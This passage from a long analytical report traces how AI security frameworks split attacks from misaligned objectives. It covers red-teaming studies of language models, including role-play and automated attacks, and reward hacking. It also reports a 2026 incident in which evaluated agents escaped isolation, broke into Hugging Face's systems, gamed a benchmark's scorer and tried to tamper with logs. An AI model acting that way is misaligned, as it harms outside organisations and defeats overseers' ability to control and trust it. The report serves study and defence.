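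The tools' future is less certain. Draper wanted a community that could carry on without DARPA, and expected IBM and Two Six to lead it. ART is doing well. An open-source foundation linked to Linux promoted it to its rank for established projects, and *Adversarial AI Testing & Evaluation* describes an extension for military uses such as drones and surveillance, which IBM worked on with a Defense Department testing programme. The original Armory is no longer under development. According to its description, it is only for GARD's own contractors, and everyone else should use a rewritten version called armory-library. When Ecosyste.ms last checked, nobody had added code to the original for more than two years, and it had a little over 200 downloads a month. Those figures leave out the new version, so they do not show whether the wider community Draper hoped for has formed.

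### SABER

In March 2025 DARPA announced Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), the closest thing GARD has to a successor. SABER focuses almost entirely on military systems, which GARD had excluded. *HR001125S0009 SABER*, DARPA's call for proposals, asks for tools and methods for a red team that will attack battlefield AI, including autonomous ground and air vehicles, and measure how the attacks affect a military operation.

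DARPA's reasons for starting its new programme, SABER, show much of what GARD had left undone. DARPA writes that researchers have usually tested adversarial attacks in simulations or in physical settings far more controlled than a battlefield, and that nobody has demonstrated them in operational conditions, so the security risks of AI already in military use remain "largely unknown". Nathaniel Bastian, the Army officer who manages SABER, said the agency knew of separate ways to attack such systems but had not fully explored how an adversary might combine them to cause real harm.

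## How the security institutions separated attacks from a system's own objectives

DARPA's programmes assume an enemy who wants an AI system to fail. OpenAI's boat-racing agent failed without an enemy when it circled a lagoon for points instead of finishing the race. If a company found the same kind of fault in a product, its engineers might look for help in each of the four frameworks.

| Framework | What the engineers would find | Why |
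|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's taxonomy (2019) | An entry for reward hacking among the accidents, with no severity rating and no procedure | Nobody tried to subvert the system |
| NIST's draft (2019) | No entry | The draft leaves out design flaws, because they are unintentional |
| Threat Matrix and ATLAS (2020 and 2021) | No technique that describes the fault, and no grounds for submitting it as a case | Each entry is something an adversary does |
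| GARD (2019 to 2024) | No test that would reveal the fault | GARD tested resistance to manipulated inputs, and the agent's inputs were genuine |

The engineers would at least get a name for the fault and a link to similar cases from Microsoft's entry, but they would get nothing from the other three.

### Overlapping authors

The agreement between the frameworks is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of the same people worked on them. Four of the five researchers who wrote the NIST draft (Tabassi et al.) worked for MITRE, and ten more MITRE staff helped with its technical review. MITRE then built the Threat Matrix with Microsoft and supplied datasets to GARD. DARPA left the design of GARD's test scenarios to a "Government Evaluator" that its call for proposals did not name.

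Some people also contributed to more than one project. MITRE's *Contributors*, which lists the people who worked on the matrix, includes Siva Kumar and Jeffrey Snover, two of the five who wrote Microsoft's taxonomy, and Keith Manville, one of the MITRE reviewers of the NIST draft. The launch version of MITRE's *Adversarial ML Threat Matrix* (2020) also credits David Slater of Two Six, the company that built GARD's testbed, and Nicolas Papernot of the University of Toronto, who had written one of NIST's five main sources.

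Such lists do not show who decided what, and collaborators did not always agree. In January 2020, Nathan VanHoudnos and two SEI colleagues told NIST that an attacker's intentions do not make an outcome a security violation. Nine months later, VanHoudnos contributed to a catalogue in which every step was still an adversary's action.

### Five barriers

The most obvious distinction is hostile intent, which Microsoft's taxonomy and NIST's draft both included in their definitions. The September draft of MITRE's *Adversarial ML Threat Matrix* (2020) informally described the whole subject as "subverting machine learning systems for fun and profit".

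People who classify failures usually have to infer intent. MITRE's *Case Studies Page* includes a case about VirusTotal, a site where people share suspicious files. Somebody used an automatic tool to make many altered copies of a common ransomware sample and uploaded them within a short time. Several security vendors began to classify the copies as ransomware, though most of them would not even run. MITRE recorded this as poisoning but gave no motive for the uploader, who might have been testing the tool. The badly configured filter in Grosse's survey did similar damage, but it would not belong in a catalogue of attacks.

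The frameworks also treat the model as property that people or organisations may or may not be able to access. Siva Kumar and colleagues define confidentiality as an assurance that the system's data, algorithm and model "are accessible only by authorized parties", and they define integrity and availability in similar terms. Nobody gained improper access to the boat, and it used only the controls its designers gave it, so its behaviour violated none of the three.

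*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) later made the same assumption explicit. It describes AI security as the interaction of an asset, an adversary and a vulnerability. The asset may be the model itself, and the paper's examples of adversaries are hackers, criminal organisations, states and malicious insiders. A model that worked against its owner's wishes would have to be both the asset and the adversary.

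In 2019 it was reasonable to think of models this way, since a face-recognition model does nothing until someone gives it an image. This view is less reasonable for agents. *Agent Security RFI*, a response to NIST's 2026 request for advice, points out that agents "select their own actions", so organisations have to trust a system's judgment as well as its execution.

MITRE's rules for admitting entries are a further barrier. For ATT&CK, the model for the matrix, MITRE currently refuses "lab-only proofs of concept" and behaviour seen only in red-team exercises, unless there is evidence that real adversaries have used it. Its rule for machine learning has always been looser. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Threat-Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024) describes that year's new ATLAS cases as based on real attacks or "realistic red teaming exercises". MITRE therefore accepts simulated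 attacks, but it has not accepted a failure with no attacker. The quality of the evidence cannot be the reason, because OpenAI published its account of the boat, whereas MITRE's page gives "None" as the source for all three of the red-team exercises by Microsoft and MITRE.

GARD's main score has a different problem, because it treats the unattacked system's performance as perfect. Suppose DARPA had scored the boat by its points. Say that human players average 100 points and the agent 120, in line with the 20 per cent advantage OpenAI reported, and that an attacker who tampers with the picture cuts the agent's score to 30. A defence that restored the agent's 120 points would have a perfect DFOM of (120 − 30)/(120 − 30) = 1, even though the boat would again be circling the lagoon instead of finishing the race. A defence that made the agent finish the race, as the designers wanted, and score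 100 points would have a DFOM of (100 − 30)/(120 − 30), or about 0.78, which is below GARD's final goal of 0.95.

If a classifier's training labels were wrong, a defence that restored its accuracy would also restore its errors. DARPA warned that one of its secondary measures, the gap between unattacked and defended accuracy, "can be gamed by use of a weak attack and weak defense". The warning was about researchers who might make their own defences look better than they were. DARPA had no reason to apply it to the systems under test, which were mostly classifiers.

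Finally, the people meant to act on these frameworks could not have fixed the boat's behaviour. Siva Kumar and colleagues wanted the bug bar to fit into a company's existing incident response and trigger "similar playbooks" to those for ordinary software flaws. MITRE presented the matrix as a way for analysts to "detect, respond, and remediate threats". Responders can disable an account, block a query or go back to an older model. The boat's behaviour did not come from anyone's account, and an older copy of the agent would have learned from the same reward. Only the agent's developers could fix the problem, by changing the reward and training the agent again.

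MITRE has since made it easier to report a failure than to get it into the catalogue. In September 2024 it launched a website where anyone can submit an AI incident, and it shares the anonymised data with a group of trusted contributors. A company could plausibly report a reward-hacking product there to warn others.

### Judging a failure by the policy it breaks

As an alternative to the intent test, which it illustrated with the winter hat, SEI asks whether a system's behaviour violated a stated policy. The table applies this policy test to six failures, assuming an ordinary policy that protects data and computers. The vase case comes from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", and the others, except the boat, are invented. None of the six has an attacker, so the intent test would exclude them all.

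| Failure | Does it violate the policy? |
|---|---|
| The boat circles for points inside its game | No. It changes no data and keeps nobody from using the game |
| A coding agent, rewarded when its program passes a set of tests, rewrites the tests although its permissions forbid it | Yes. It modified files without authorisation |
| The same agent rewrites tests that it has permission to change | No |
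| An agent copies private files to an outside service because that service works faster | Yes. Outsiders can now read the files |
| A video service's recommender keeps people watching by showing them angrier and angrier videos | No. It exposes no data and does what its owner rewards |
| A cleaning robot knocks over a vase on its way to move a box | No, unless the policy also covers physical property |

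The two coding agents do the same thing for the same reason, but it counts as a security violation only if the agent lacked permission, and otherwise as a disappointing result. This distinction is a poor way to find bad objectives, but it lets an owner expose some of them by tightening permissions. If the tests are read-only, a log records the agent's attempt to rewrite them, and someone may ask why it tried. Amodei and colleagues suggested sandboxes and trip wires in 2016 partly for such purposes. These measures do not change the objective, but they limit the damage while people work out what went wrong.

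NIST's January 2026 request comes close to a policy test because it covers models that nobody has attacked. But NIST asked only about agents that can make "persistent changes outside of the AI agent system itself", which leaves out the boat. NIST mentioned least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions it needs, as a protection that organisations already used. It also asked how people could undo an agent's unwanted actions. Both measures work whether an attacker or a bad objective caused the trouble.

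Respondents seem to have found this approach workable. In *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (2026), Riggs, Hamin and colleagues report widespread agreement that the basic principles of cybersecurity still apply to agents but need adapting. This agreement may partly reflect who answers a request about security.

One of the replies, Princeton University's *RFC AI Agent Security*, shows how a policy test could be applied too broadly. It argues that agents "need not be misaligned to pose a threat", because the same agent often produces different outcomes when it repeats a task under identical conditions. An unreliable agent can indeed break a policy. If it exposes a customer's file in one run out of fifty, the customer is harmed whatever the cause. But an agent that writes a good report one day and a poor one the next has a quality problem. If security staff had to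 deal with all unreliable behaviour, they would be responsible for whether the product worked, and serious breaches would compete for their attention with bad reports.

An owner could stretch the test further by adding a policy rule that the system must pursue the intended objective. The boat would then violate the policy, but so would nearly every software bug. The rule would also be hard to apply because someone would have to specify the intended objective, and the boat's designers had already done that incorrectly.

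Prohibitions are easier to write. "Do not change files outside this folder" is clear even to somebody who doesn't know what the agent is for. However, training can lead a system to do something harmful that no prohibition covers. A policy also protects the interests of whoever wrote it. The owner of the video service might be content with the recommender, and its angry viewers would have no policy to appeal to.

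A policy test would therefore cover failures of a system's objectives when they damage something its owner already protects. These include many of the failures a company would most want to hear about, but the test would still miss a system that pursues the wrong goal without exceeding its permissions.

### Other explanations for the omission

The frameworks left out misaligned objectives, but the people who wrote them may not have meant to exclude alignment. No participant seems to have published an account of deciding whether to include it, so the evidence is mostly what people wrote at the time.

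The institutions may have copied a division that researchers had already made between attacks and misaligned objectives. If so, institutions that covered only attacks should have drawn only on the attack literature. NIST's draft fits this account well, since none of its sources was a paper on alignment. But it doesn't explain why Microsoft's procedures covered only attacks, since the company's taxonomy drew on both literatures.

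At least one group of safety researchers also treated a system's objective and its robustness as parts of one problem. DeepMind's 2018 post "Building safe artificial intelligence: specification, robustness, and assurance", which Microsoft cited in discussing accidents, covers both specification (whether the objective is the right one) and robustness (whether the system withstands disturbance).

Data on collaboration between alignment and adversarial machine learning researchers would be better evidence, but the available data compare AI safety with AI ethics. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) analyses 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and finds that over 80 per cent of collaborations stayed within one of those two fields. This period also begins after Microsoft, NIST and DARPA had set their scopes. The study does show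 that researchers who all say they want harmless AI can form separate groups, which makes a similar division between alignment and security researchers more plausible.

*AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) is more relevant. It maps which terms occur together in the titles and abstracts of peer-reviewed AI safety papers, and adversarial attacks and defences form one of its four clusters. This result can support either side, since attacks appear within AI safety but apart from its other topics. Terms can also form separate clusters when the same people write about several subjects. Counting how often alignment papers and attack papers cited each other before 2019 would be a more direct test.

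Misaligned objectives may also have been left out because most AI systems at the time were classifiers, which answer one question at a time and have few objectives to get wrong. If so, the frameworks would have been written with little but classifiers in mind, and would have begun to cover misaligned objectives once agents became common.

The cases in the matrix support the first prediction. None of the eleven cases on MITRE's page involves an agent that learned to pursue a reward. Most concern filters, malware detectors, or systems that recognise faces and images. The exceptions include GPT-2, Tay and a study in which Berkeley researchers copied commercial translation services, then used the copy to make Google Translate drop sentences or produce vulgar ones.

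The institutions did know about agents, but the NIST draft and GARD allowed for reinforcement learning only as a possible target of attack. DARPA noted that attacks had so far focused on classifiers and said that GARD would also consider "detection, localization, prediction, and decisions."

The second prediction has been half right. NIST's 2026 request includes misaligned objectives, but the newer agent techniques in ATLAS do not. Classifiers can also have bad objectives. A model that learns to select job applicants by copying past decisions will reproduce any flaws in them while appearing highly accurate. I think the prevalence of classifiers explains why leaving out misaligned objectives seemed unimportant better than it explains why the definitions required an attacker.

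Alignment researchers may also have had little reason to take part, since they had their own organisations, such as MIRI. Lin and colleagues trace alignment's early concerns to debates about hypothetical superintelligence from the mid-2000s, which few security analysts would have seen as their problem. The list of contributors to the matrix is consistent with this explanation. It includes staff from Microsoft, MITRE, IBM, NVIDIA, Bosch, Airbus, security firms and several universities, but nobody from MIRI, OpenAI or DeepMind.

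Alignment researchers did not take part, and they may have declined or never been asked. The organisers wanted help cataloguing attacks for analysts, so an alignment researcher would have had no obvious task.

The scopes also excluded other things, such as data biases at NIST, random noise in GARD and fog on a photograph at Microsoft, which suggests that nobody singled out alignment. If the writers had objected to alignment in particular, some would probably have named it, but none did. The closest is DARPA's exclusion of "agent models", but DARPA still allowed bidders to use methods from that field if they could show that the methods helped.

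This explanation fits the original scopes better than the later ones, because some of the other excluded subjects returned sooner than misaligned objectives did. MITRE's 2023 fact sheet invited readers to help shape tools for "bias, privacy, and other critical aspects of AI assurance". That same year, Microsoft issued a bug bar for AI systems that covered harmful content. NIST did not ask about misaligned objectives until 2026. The difference may be because companies were already getting public complaints about biased and offensive systems, while reward hacking still happened mostly in laboratories.

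These explanations are compatible. Inheritance from the literature explains NIST's approach well, and the prevalence of classifiers explains much of GARD's. Neither explains why Microsoft listed reward hacking but provided no procedure for it. The simplest explanation for that omission is that security staff wrote the procedures for other security staff.

### The case for keeping safety and security apart

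Some researchers think the division is right, whatever its origin. Lin and colleagues at Ohio State University want to define AI safety as preventing unintended harm and AI security as resisting intentional attacks, and they put misaligned objectives under safety.

They explain the difference with Alice and Bob, who send each other messages. Noise on the line may corrupt a message by accident. Alice can guard against this with a checksum, a short number calculated from the message, which Bob recalculates when the message arrives. If the numbers differ, something was corrupted on the way. But a checksum doesn't protect against Eve, who alters messages on purpose, because she can calculate a new number to match her altered version. To detect Eve's changes, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key she shares with Bob, which Eve can't imitate. Accidents and attacks therefore need different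 tools, and someone who confuses them may choose one that doesn't work.

Lin and colleagues expect practical benefits from keeping safety and security apart. Researchers would know which methods suit their problem, and funders could see which kind of risk their money was reducing. Regulators could require thorough testing before release for safety and incident response plans for security. A single label for both would make it harder to see what a particular system needs. A self-driving car may be safe in normal traffic but easy to hack, while a medical system may protect its records well and still be biased.

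The history of the frameworks gives this argument some support. The Threat Matrix was useful to analysts because it resembled a framework they already used and described behaviour they might be able to detect. If MITRE had added every way a model can go wrong, analysts would have had to pick out the few entries they could act on. A narrow scope also let DARPA define a score and build a testbed within a few years, and nobody had an equivalent score for whether a system's objective was right.

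Qi and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, argue for managing safety and security together, but they give another reason to judge them by different standards. They point out that some safety measures reduce accidental harm even though an attacker could defeat them. A security team that rejected every measure an attacker could defeat would leave ordinary users worse off.

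### The case against

The Alice and Bob example does not fit the failure most relevant here, in which a designer writes the wrong reward. In that case the message arrives exactly as Alice sent it, but she wrote something other than what she meant. Neither a checksum nor a secret key would detect the error. Lin and colleagues class misaligned objectives as a safety problem, but the safety tool in their example, the checksum, deals with noise.

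Eve can get past the checksum because she can adapt to it, and a system in training can adapt too, without any malice. Suppose the boat's designers add a detector that deducts points whenever the boat goes round in a small circle. Further training may produce a wider loop that the detector misses. The designers therefore need to know whether something will search for a way past a check, and the searcher's intentions hardly matter. Yudkowsky's Coral made this point about optimisation. As long as the reward is wrong, the designers may need the kind of check that would stop Eve.

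Lin and colleagues accept that the two sides affect each other. In their example, misaligned safety objectives make a system too trusting, so an attacker can more easily manipulate it with a planted instruction. A security team that took the objective for granted could keep blocking such instructions without addressing the cause.

Lin and colleagues observe that the International AI Safety Report, a large expert review published in 2025, counts malicious use as a safety risk and includes preventing AI from "being used for nefarious purposes" in its definition of safety. They think this causes confusion. This widely read account of AI safety therefore covers both attackers and bad objectives, while every entry in the main catalogue of attacks on AI still requires an adversary.

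Dividing responsibility for attacks and accidents works only if someone takes on each. According to Lin and colleagues, Qi's group looks to aviation and nuclear power, which often separate accidents from malicious acts and could teach AI developers to pursue both sets of aims explicitly. An airline needs different experts for hijackings and engine failures, but it needs procedures for both. In 2019, Microsoft's guidance left engineers in roughly the position of an airline with procedures only for hijackings.

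## Language models and agents that did not fit the division

While Microsoft, MITRE, NIST and DARPA were deciding what their frameworks would cover, some researchers, mostly from AI laboratories and safety organisations, worked on attacks and misaligned objectives together. By 2022 they were using attackers' methods to find faults that no attacker had caused.

### One agenda for attacks and objectives

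*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) presented four problems as ready for research. Robustness means withstanding attacks and unusual events. Monitoring means noticing misuse, mistakes and hidden behaviour. Alignment means giving systems objectives that represent what people value. Systemic safety means protecting the surroundings in which AI systems operate, for example by using machine learning to detect cyberattacks. Jacob Steinhardt and John Schulman co-wrote both this paper and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), which had left malicious attacks to a neighbouring field.

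Robustness covers both accidents and attacks. A driving system may encounter a stop sign printed on a shirt, fixed to the side of a bus or held upside down by a traffic officer. It may also encounter a sign that somebody altered to deceive it. Hendrycks and colleagues suggested that a system built to withstand an adversary's worst attacks might also handle rare accidents better. Their suggestion is compatible with DARPA's decision to leave random noise out of GARD, since defending against attacks may help with accidents even if defending against accidents does little against attacks.

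Hendrycks and colleagues listed OpenAI's boat race under alignment, as a case of proxy gaming, and wrote that both "optimizers and adversaries" can game a proxy. A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what people want, as the boat's points were for racing well.

Hendrycks and colleagues' main technical argument concerns rewards that, unlike the boat's points, are learned. Developers of language models often train a second network to predict which answers people will approve of, and use its score as the reward. This network makes errors, and training a system to get high scores can lead it to exploit them. In Biggio and Roli's formula, A would be the reward network's score, D′ the system's behaviour and Φ everything the system can do. An output that earns a high score but deserves a low one is much like an adversarial example, although no outsider made it. They concluded that researchers should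 make learned rewards robust to adversaries and regularly test them for loopholes.

They also discussed backdoors, which people plant deliberately, alongside dangerous abilities that appear unintentionally in training. Researchers could test detection tools for both by planting a hidden function and seeing whether the tools find it. A system might even learn to deceive the people who rate it, "not out of malice" but because deception raises its score. As evidence that incentives can produce such behaviour, they cited Volkswagen, which designed cars to get past emissions monitors.

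The paper is good evidence that some researchers saw the two problems as related, but it reports no experiments, so it does not show how well the shared methods would work.

### Training against rare failures

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried one of those methods in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022). They wanted to build systems that avoid even a single catastrophic failure. Paul Christiano, another author of "Concrete Problems", had proposed the project. DARPA considered adversarial training the most promising defence against attacks, and the Redwood researchers used it against failures that might happen with or without an attacker.

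The researchers used a mild stand-in for a catastrophe, an injury to a character in a story. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth, in which no character was supposed to be injured. A second model, the filter, scored each proposed sentence for injury and rejected any that scored above roughly 0.2 per cent.

The researchers first trained the filter on 166,210 labelled snippets of fan fiction. They then attacked it in three rounds and retrained it on the results. In the first round, contractors wrote passages that described an injury but got past the filter. In the second, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased those passages. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the filter's score and suggested replacements that would lower it. Redwood's attackers could write anything, whereas most earlier work on images had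 limited attackers to small changes.

The training made failures harder to find. Contractors using the tool took an average of 13 minutes to get an injury past the original filter and 26 minutes to get one past the final filter. For contractors without the tool, the average rose from 20 minutes to 44.

It is unclear whether failures also became rarer. The researchers tried both filters on about 100,000 ordinary snippets, 2,447 of which described an injury, and each filter missed two of those. A count of two is compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.3 per cent, so this test could not have detected even a halving of the rate. Much of the reliability came from the strict threshold, which also blocked about a quarter of the harmless sentences. That mattered little here because the story generator could write another sentence, and human raters liked the filtered stories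 almost as much as the unfiltered ones, but a system that has to act at once could not discard a quarter of its good answers.

The longer search times also depended on who was searching. Against the later filters, contractors tended to submit borderline cases, such as a story in which a character sees her father in the afterlife. Redwood's own staff used the same tool with different tactics and got descriptions of direct injuries past the filter. Biggio and Roli had warned security testers about this problem with weak attacks.

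Ziegler and colleagues also knew exactly what they wanted to forbid. Labellers could recognise an injury, so the experiment tried to make a system follow a rule. It would not have revealed a mistake in the rule itself.

### One language model testing another

In February 2022, Perez, Huang and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, published *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. They used a language model instead of human attackers to test a chatbot built on Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. Their first example of what such testing should prevent was Microsoft's chatbot Tay.

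In their method, a "red" language model writes questions, the chatbot answers them, and a classifier judges whether each answer is offensive. In the simplest version, the researchers only prompted the red model to continue a list of questions to ask someone. It wrote half a million questions, and 18,444 of the chatbot's replies (3.7 per cent) were offensive.

Only about 2.3 per cent of the questions, roughly 11,500, were themselves offensive. Even if all of these had drawn offensive replies, some 7,000 offensive replies must have followed inoffensive questions. An ordinary user who asked one of those questions would have received an offensive reply without attacking the model.

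To find harder questions, the researchers trained the red model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when the chatbot gave offensive replies. The success rate rose to over 40 per cent, but 78 per cent of the questions then contained the word "invisible", as in asking what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. The red model had found a pattern that earned reward and repeated it, so the testing tool had a small reward problem itself. The researchers had added a penalty to keep the questions varied, and when they made it stronger, the questions were about as varied and difficult as ones written by paid human adversaries.

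Perez and colleagues also looked for leaks. In 1,709 replies to the half-million questions, the chatbot repeated at least 13 consecutive words from its training data. When the red model asked 100,000 questions about phone numbers, 3,206 replies contained a number, and the chatbot sometimes gave a hospital's or a private person's number as its own. Security staff would call a leaked private number a breach of confidentiality. In its 2019 list, Microsoft had attributed such leaks to an attacker's careful queries, but this chatbot leaked numbers when politely asked.

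An automatic red team relies on a classifier to detect harm, so it finds only the kinds that its designers thought to define. Perez and colleagues acknowledged that a classifier for hate speech will not detect misinformation.

### Hired attackers

For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic hired 324 crowdworkers in the United States, who made 38,961 attempts to get a chatbot to say something harmful. At each turn, the worker saw two possible replies and chose the more harmful one. After each attempt, the worker rated its success from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). The co-authors included Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who had described the boat race while at OpenAI.

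The chatbots came in three sizes, from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters, and four kinds:

- a plain language model, shown one example of a conversation;
- the same model, shown 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation;
- a model that wrote 16 replies, from which a scoring model picked the two least harmful;
- a model trained by reinforcement learning to raise the scoring model's score.

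Ganguli and colleagues reported that, by the scoring model's measure, the chatbots trained by reinforcement learning became harder to attack as they grew, while the other three kinds did not. They noted that training had rewarded the reinforcement learning chatbots for doing well on that same measure. The workers' own ratings, which training had not targeted, showed no clear trend with size. The larger reinforcement learning chatbots may have been safer, or they may only have been better at satisfying the scoring model, a weakness that Hendrycks and colleagues had described a year earlier. The chatbots that chose among 16 replies were the hardest to attack, though partly because they dodged questions.

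The researchers deliberately left "harmful" undefined. When three reviewers each re-rated a sample of 1,000 conversations, they often disagreed about whether an attack had worked. Agreement among the three reviewers and the worker who had made the attack was 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The highest agreement was 0.55, among the reviewers alone when the ratings were reduced to success or failure.

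About 50 workers produced some 80 per cent of the attacks. Most workers earned a fixed sum for each set of five conversations, and some met the quota by reusing a template, such as asking for an insulting word for one group after another. None of the attacks concerned the models' ability to write code, although their training data included code. Anthropic's staff also found a kind of attack that was missing from the workers' attempts, in which the tester asks the model to play a malevolent character.

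### What the term "red team" kept and dropped

*Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces red teaming to American military simulations of the 1960s, which tried to anticipate Soviet threats. The table compares how the three studies of 2022 used red teaming or something close to it.

| | Redwood Research | DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Paid contractors, with and without a tool | A language model | 324 crowdworkers |
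| System tested | A filter for descriptions of injury | One chatbot | Chatbots of three sizes and four kinds |
| Judge of failure | Human labellers | A classifier | The attacker, and a model trained on attackers' choices |
| Fault sought | A missed injury | Offensive replies, leaks and bias | Anything the attacker thought harmful |

As in security testing, the testers acted as attackers with the owner's permission. Perez and colleagues also used the security argument for testing early. An outside adversary needs only one attack to succeed, while a company has to stop them all. But the company's own testers can study the model's training data, send as many queries as they like and start before anyone else.

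Red teams testing language models dropped the assumption that an intruder gains something from an attack. In Microsoft's Azure exercise, the team stole files and overloaded a machine, as a criminal might. A worker who got Anthropic's chatbot to produce an insult had stolen nothing. The fault was in what the model had learned to say, and in ordinary use the person insulted might be the one typing.

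Ganguli's testers also had no written standard for what counted as a failure. SEI had told NIST that a system can be secure only relative to a policy, and the reviewers' low agreement suggests how inconsistent judgments can be without one. A policy would have made the ratings more consistent, but it would also have steered the testers toward particular harms, and the researchers wanted them to think of harms for themselves.

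### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

A chatbot test shows what a model says in a short conversation, but an agent may work on a task for days, and by 2026 an agent's faults could affect other people's computers.

In July 2026 several models got round the controls that isolated them from the internet while OpenAI was evaluating their hacking abilities. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model running with reduced safeguards.

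The agents were taking a benchmark called ExploitGym. At the end of July, Fortune (2026) reported that they had searched Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would help them pass. OpenAI said the agents had no malicious intent and had acted "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's postmortem, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been fairly cautious as it mapped out what it could do.

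An outside investigation gave a somewhat different motive. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices and described what they learned in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that about 1,200 agents took part between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours they had a cheat that worked across the whole benchmark. They then spent days trying to trick the scorer into accepting such cheats, and even tried to tamper with logs. On this account, the agents already had a way to cheat and were trying to get credit for it.

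The August account is probably better because the investigators studied the agents' reasoning as well as their actions, but it rests on a short visit to the company under investigation. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

Like the boat in the lagoon, the agents pursued a score in a way that defeated its purpose. The boat never left its game, but the agents, in search of a higher score, entered the systems of a company that was not being tested.

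OpenAI's description of the incident changed. In its first notice, published on 21 July under the heading "Security", OpenAI (2026) called it a "security incident". On 26 August the company wrote that the agents' actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". According to CyberScoop, OpenAI found in its technical report that the behaviour had emerged more than two months before the break-in, and concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had.

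The plan of action in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* covers both, with tighter network protection, monitoring of the reasoning that models write out as they work, changes to how the company trains models, and a stronger incident response process.

Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its own models had breached three organisations. Whether that counts as a fault in the models' objectives depends on whether they had reason to think those organisations were part of a test. According to The Decoder's summary of METR's views, Anthropic had also reported agents that escaped their sandboxes to cheat on tasks. METR had documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. It is hard to estimate from that number how often agents misbehave without knowing how many runs went well.

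### Where the frameworks put the Hugging Face case

For Hugging Face, the incident was in one respect an ordinary intrusion, because an unauthorised party had got into its systems. But the intruder was OpenAI's own product. The table shows the result of applying each framework's test to the incident.

| Framework | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's taxonomy (2019) | Did an active adversary try to subvert the system? | Unclear. The agents subverted systems to reach a goal, but the taxonomy lists reward hacking as an accident |
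| NIST's draft (2019) | Did anyone have malevolent intentions? | Out of scope, if the agents meant no harm |
| SEI's comments (2020) | Did the behaviour break a policy? | A security violation at both companies |
| ATLAS | What did the adversary do? | Describable only if the agents count as the adversary |
| NIST's 2025 edition | Did somebody use the system adversarially? | Out of scope, because nobody attacked OpenAI's models |
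| Request for information on agents (2026) | Does an uncompromised model threaten confidentiality, integrity or availability? | In scope |

MITRE defines each ATLAS tactic as something an adversary does to or through an AI system. An analyst at Hugging Face could treat the agents as the adversary and record each step of the break-in in ATT&CK's terms, if not in ATLAS's. An analyst at OpenAI would have more trouble, because the agents were also the AI system that the company was supposed to protect. The benchmark's scorer was the closest thing to a victim of a machine-learning attack, and the attacker was the system it was scoring.

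Six months before the break-in, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation counted such cases as a security risk in its request for advice on agents. NIST wrote in the announcement that models may harm security "even in the absence of adversarial inputs".

In its request, the centre generally did not want comments on people who misuse agents to carry out cyberattacks, which NIST covers in separate guidelines. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents falls within the request because nobody ordered it, and would largely have fallen outside if a criminal had. The 2019 draft would have excluded the break-in because no malicious person was involved.

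Several of the centre's questions fit the July incident well. It asked whether the risks differ when a company runs an agent internally, what new threats arise when many agents work together, and how to manage agents' dealings with outside web services. Most of the protections it gave as examples contain an agent by restricting its tools, monitoring it or requiring a person to approve important actions. Only one concerns the model itself, and it is resistance to a type of attack, prompt injection. None concerns training a model to pursue a better objective.

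Riggs and colleagues found that respondents widely agreed that agents bring new security threats and that worry about these threats is holding back adoption. In its reply, the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, warned of a "synthetic insider threat", an agent that uses legitimate access to pursue a misaligned objective. Such an agent could collect data and passwords through steps that each break no rule, and it would have no colleagues to notice that it was acting strangely.

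The institute was describing what a capable agent could do in principle. The agents in July were less subtle, since they used unauthorised channels and got past controls. The comparison with an insider is still useful, because security staff already have some experience of planning for employees who abuse their access.

METR wants AI companies to log agent incidents systematically and to investigate the most serious ones in depth. Investigators would ask what "motives" drove the misbehaviour and how training and deployment had produced them. SEI had argued that defenders should not need to know an intruder's intentions before responding, which remains good advice during an intrusion. But when the intruder is the company's own agent, its developers need to know the agent's objective before they can correct it and prevent another intrusion.
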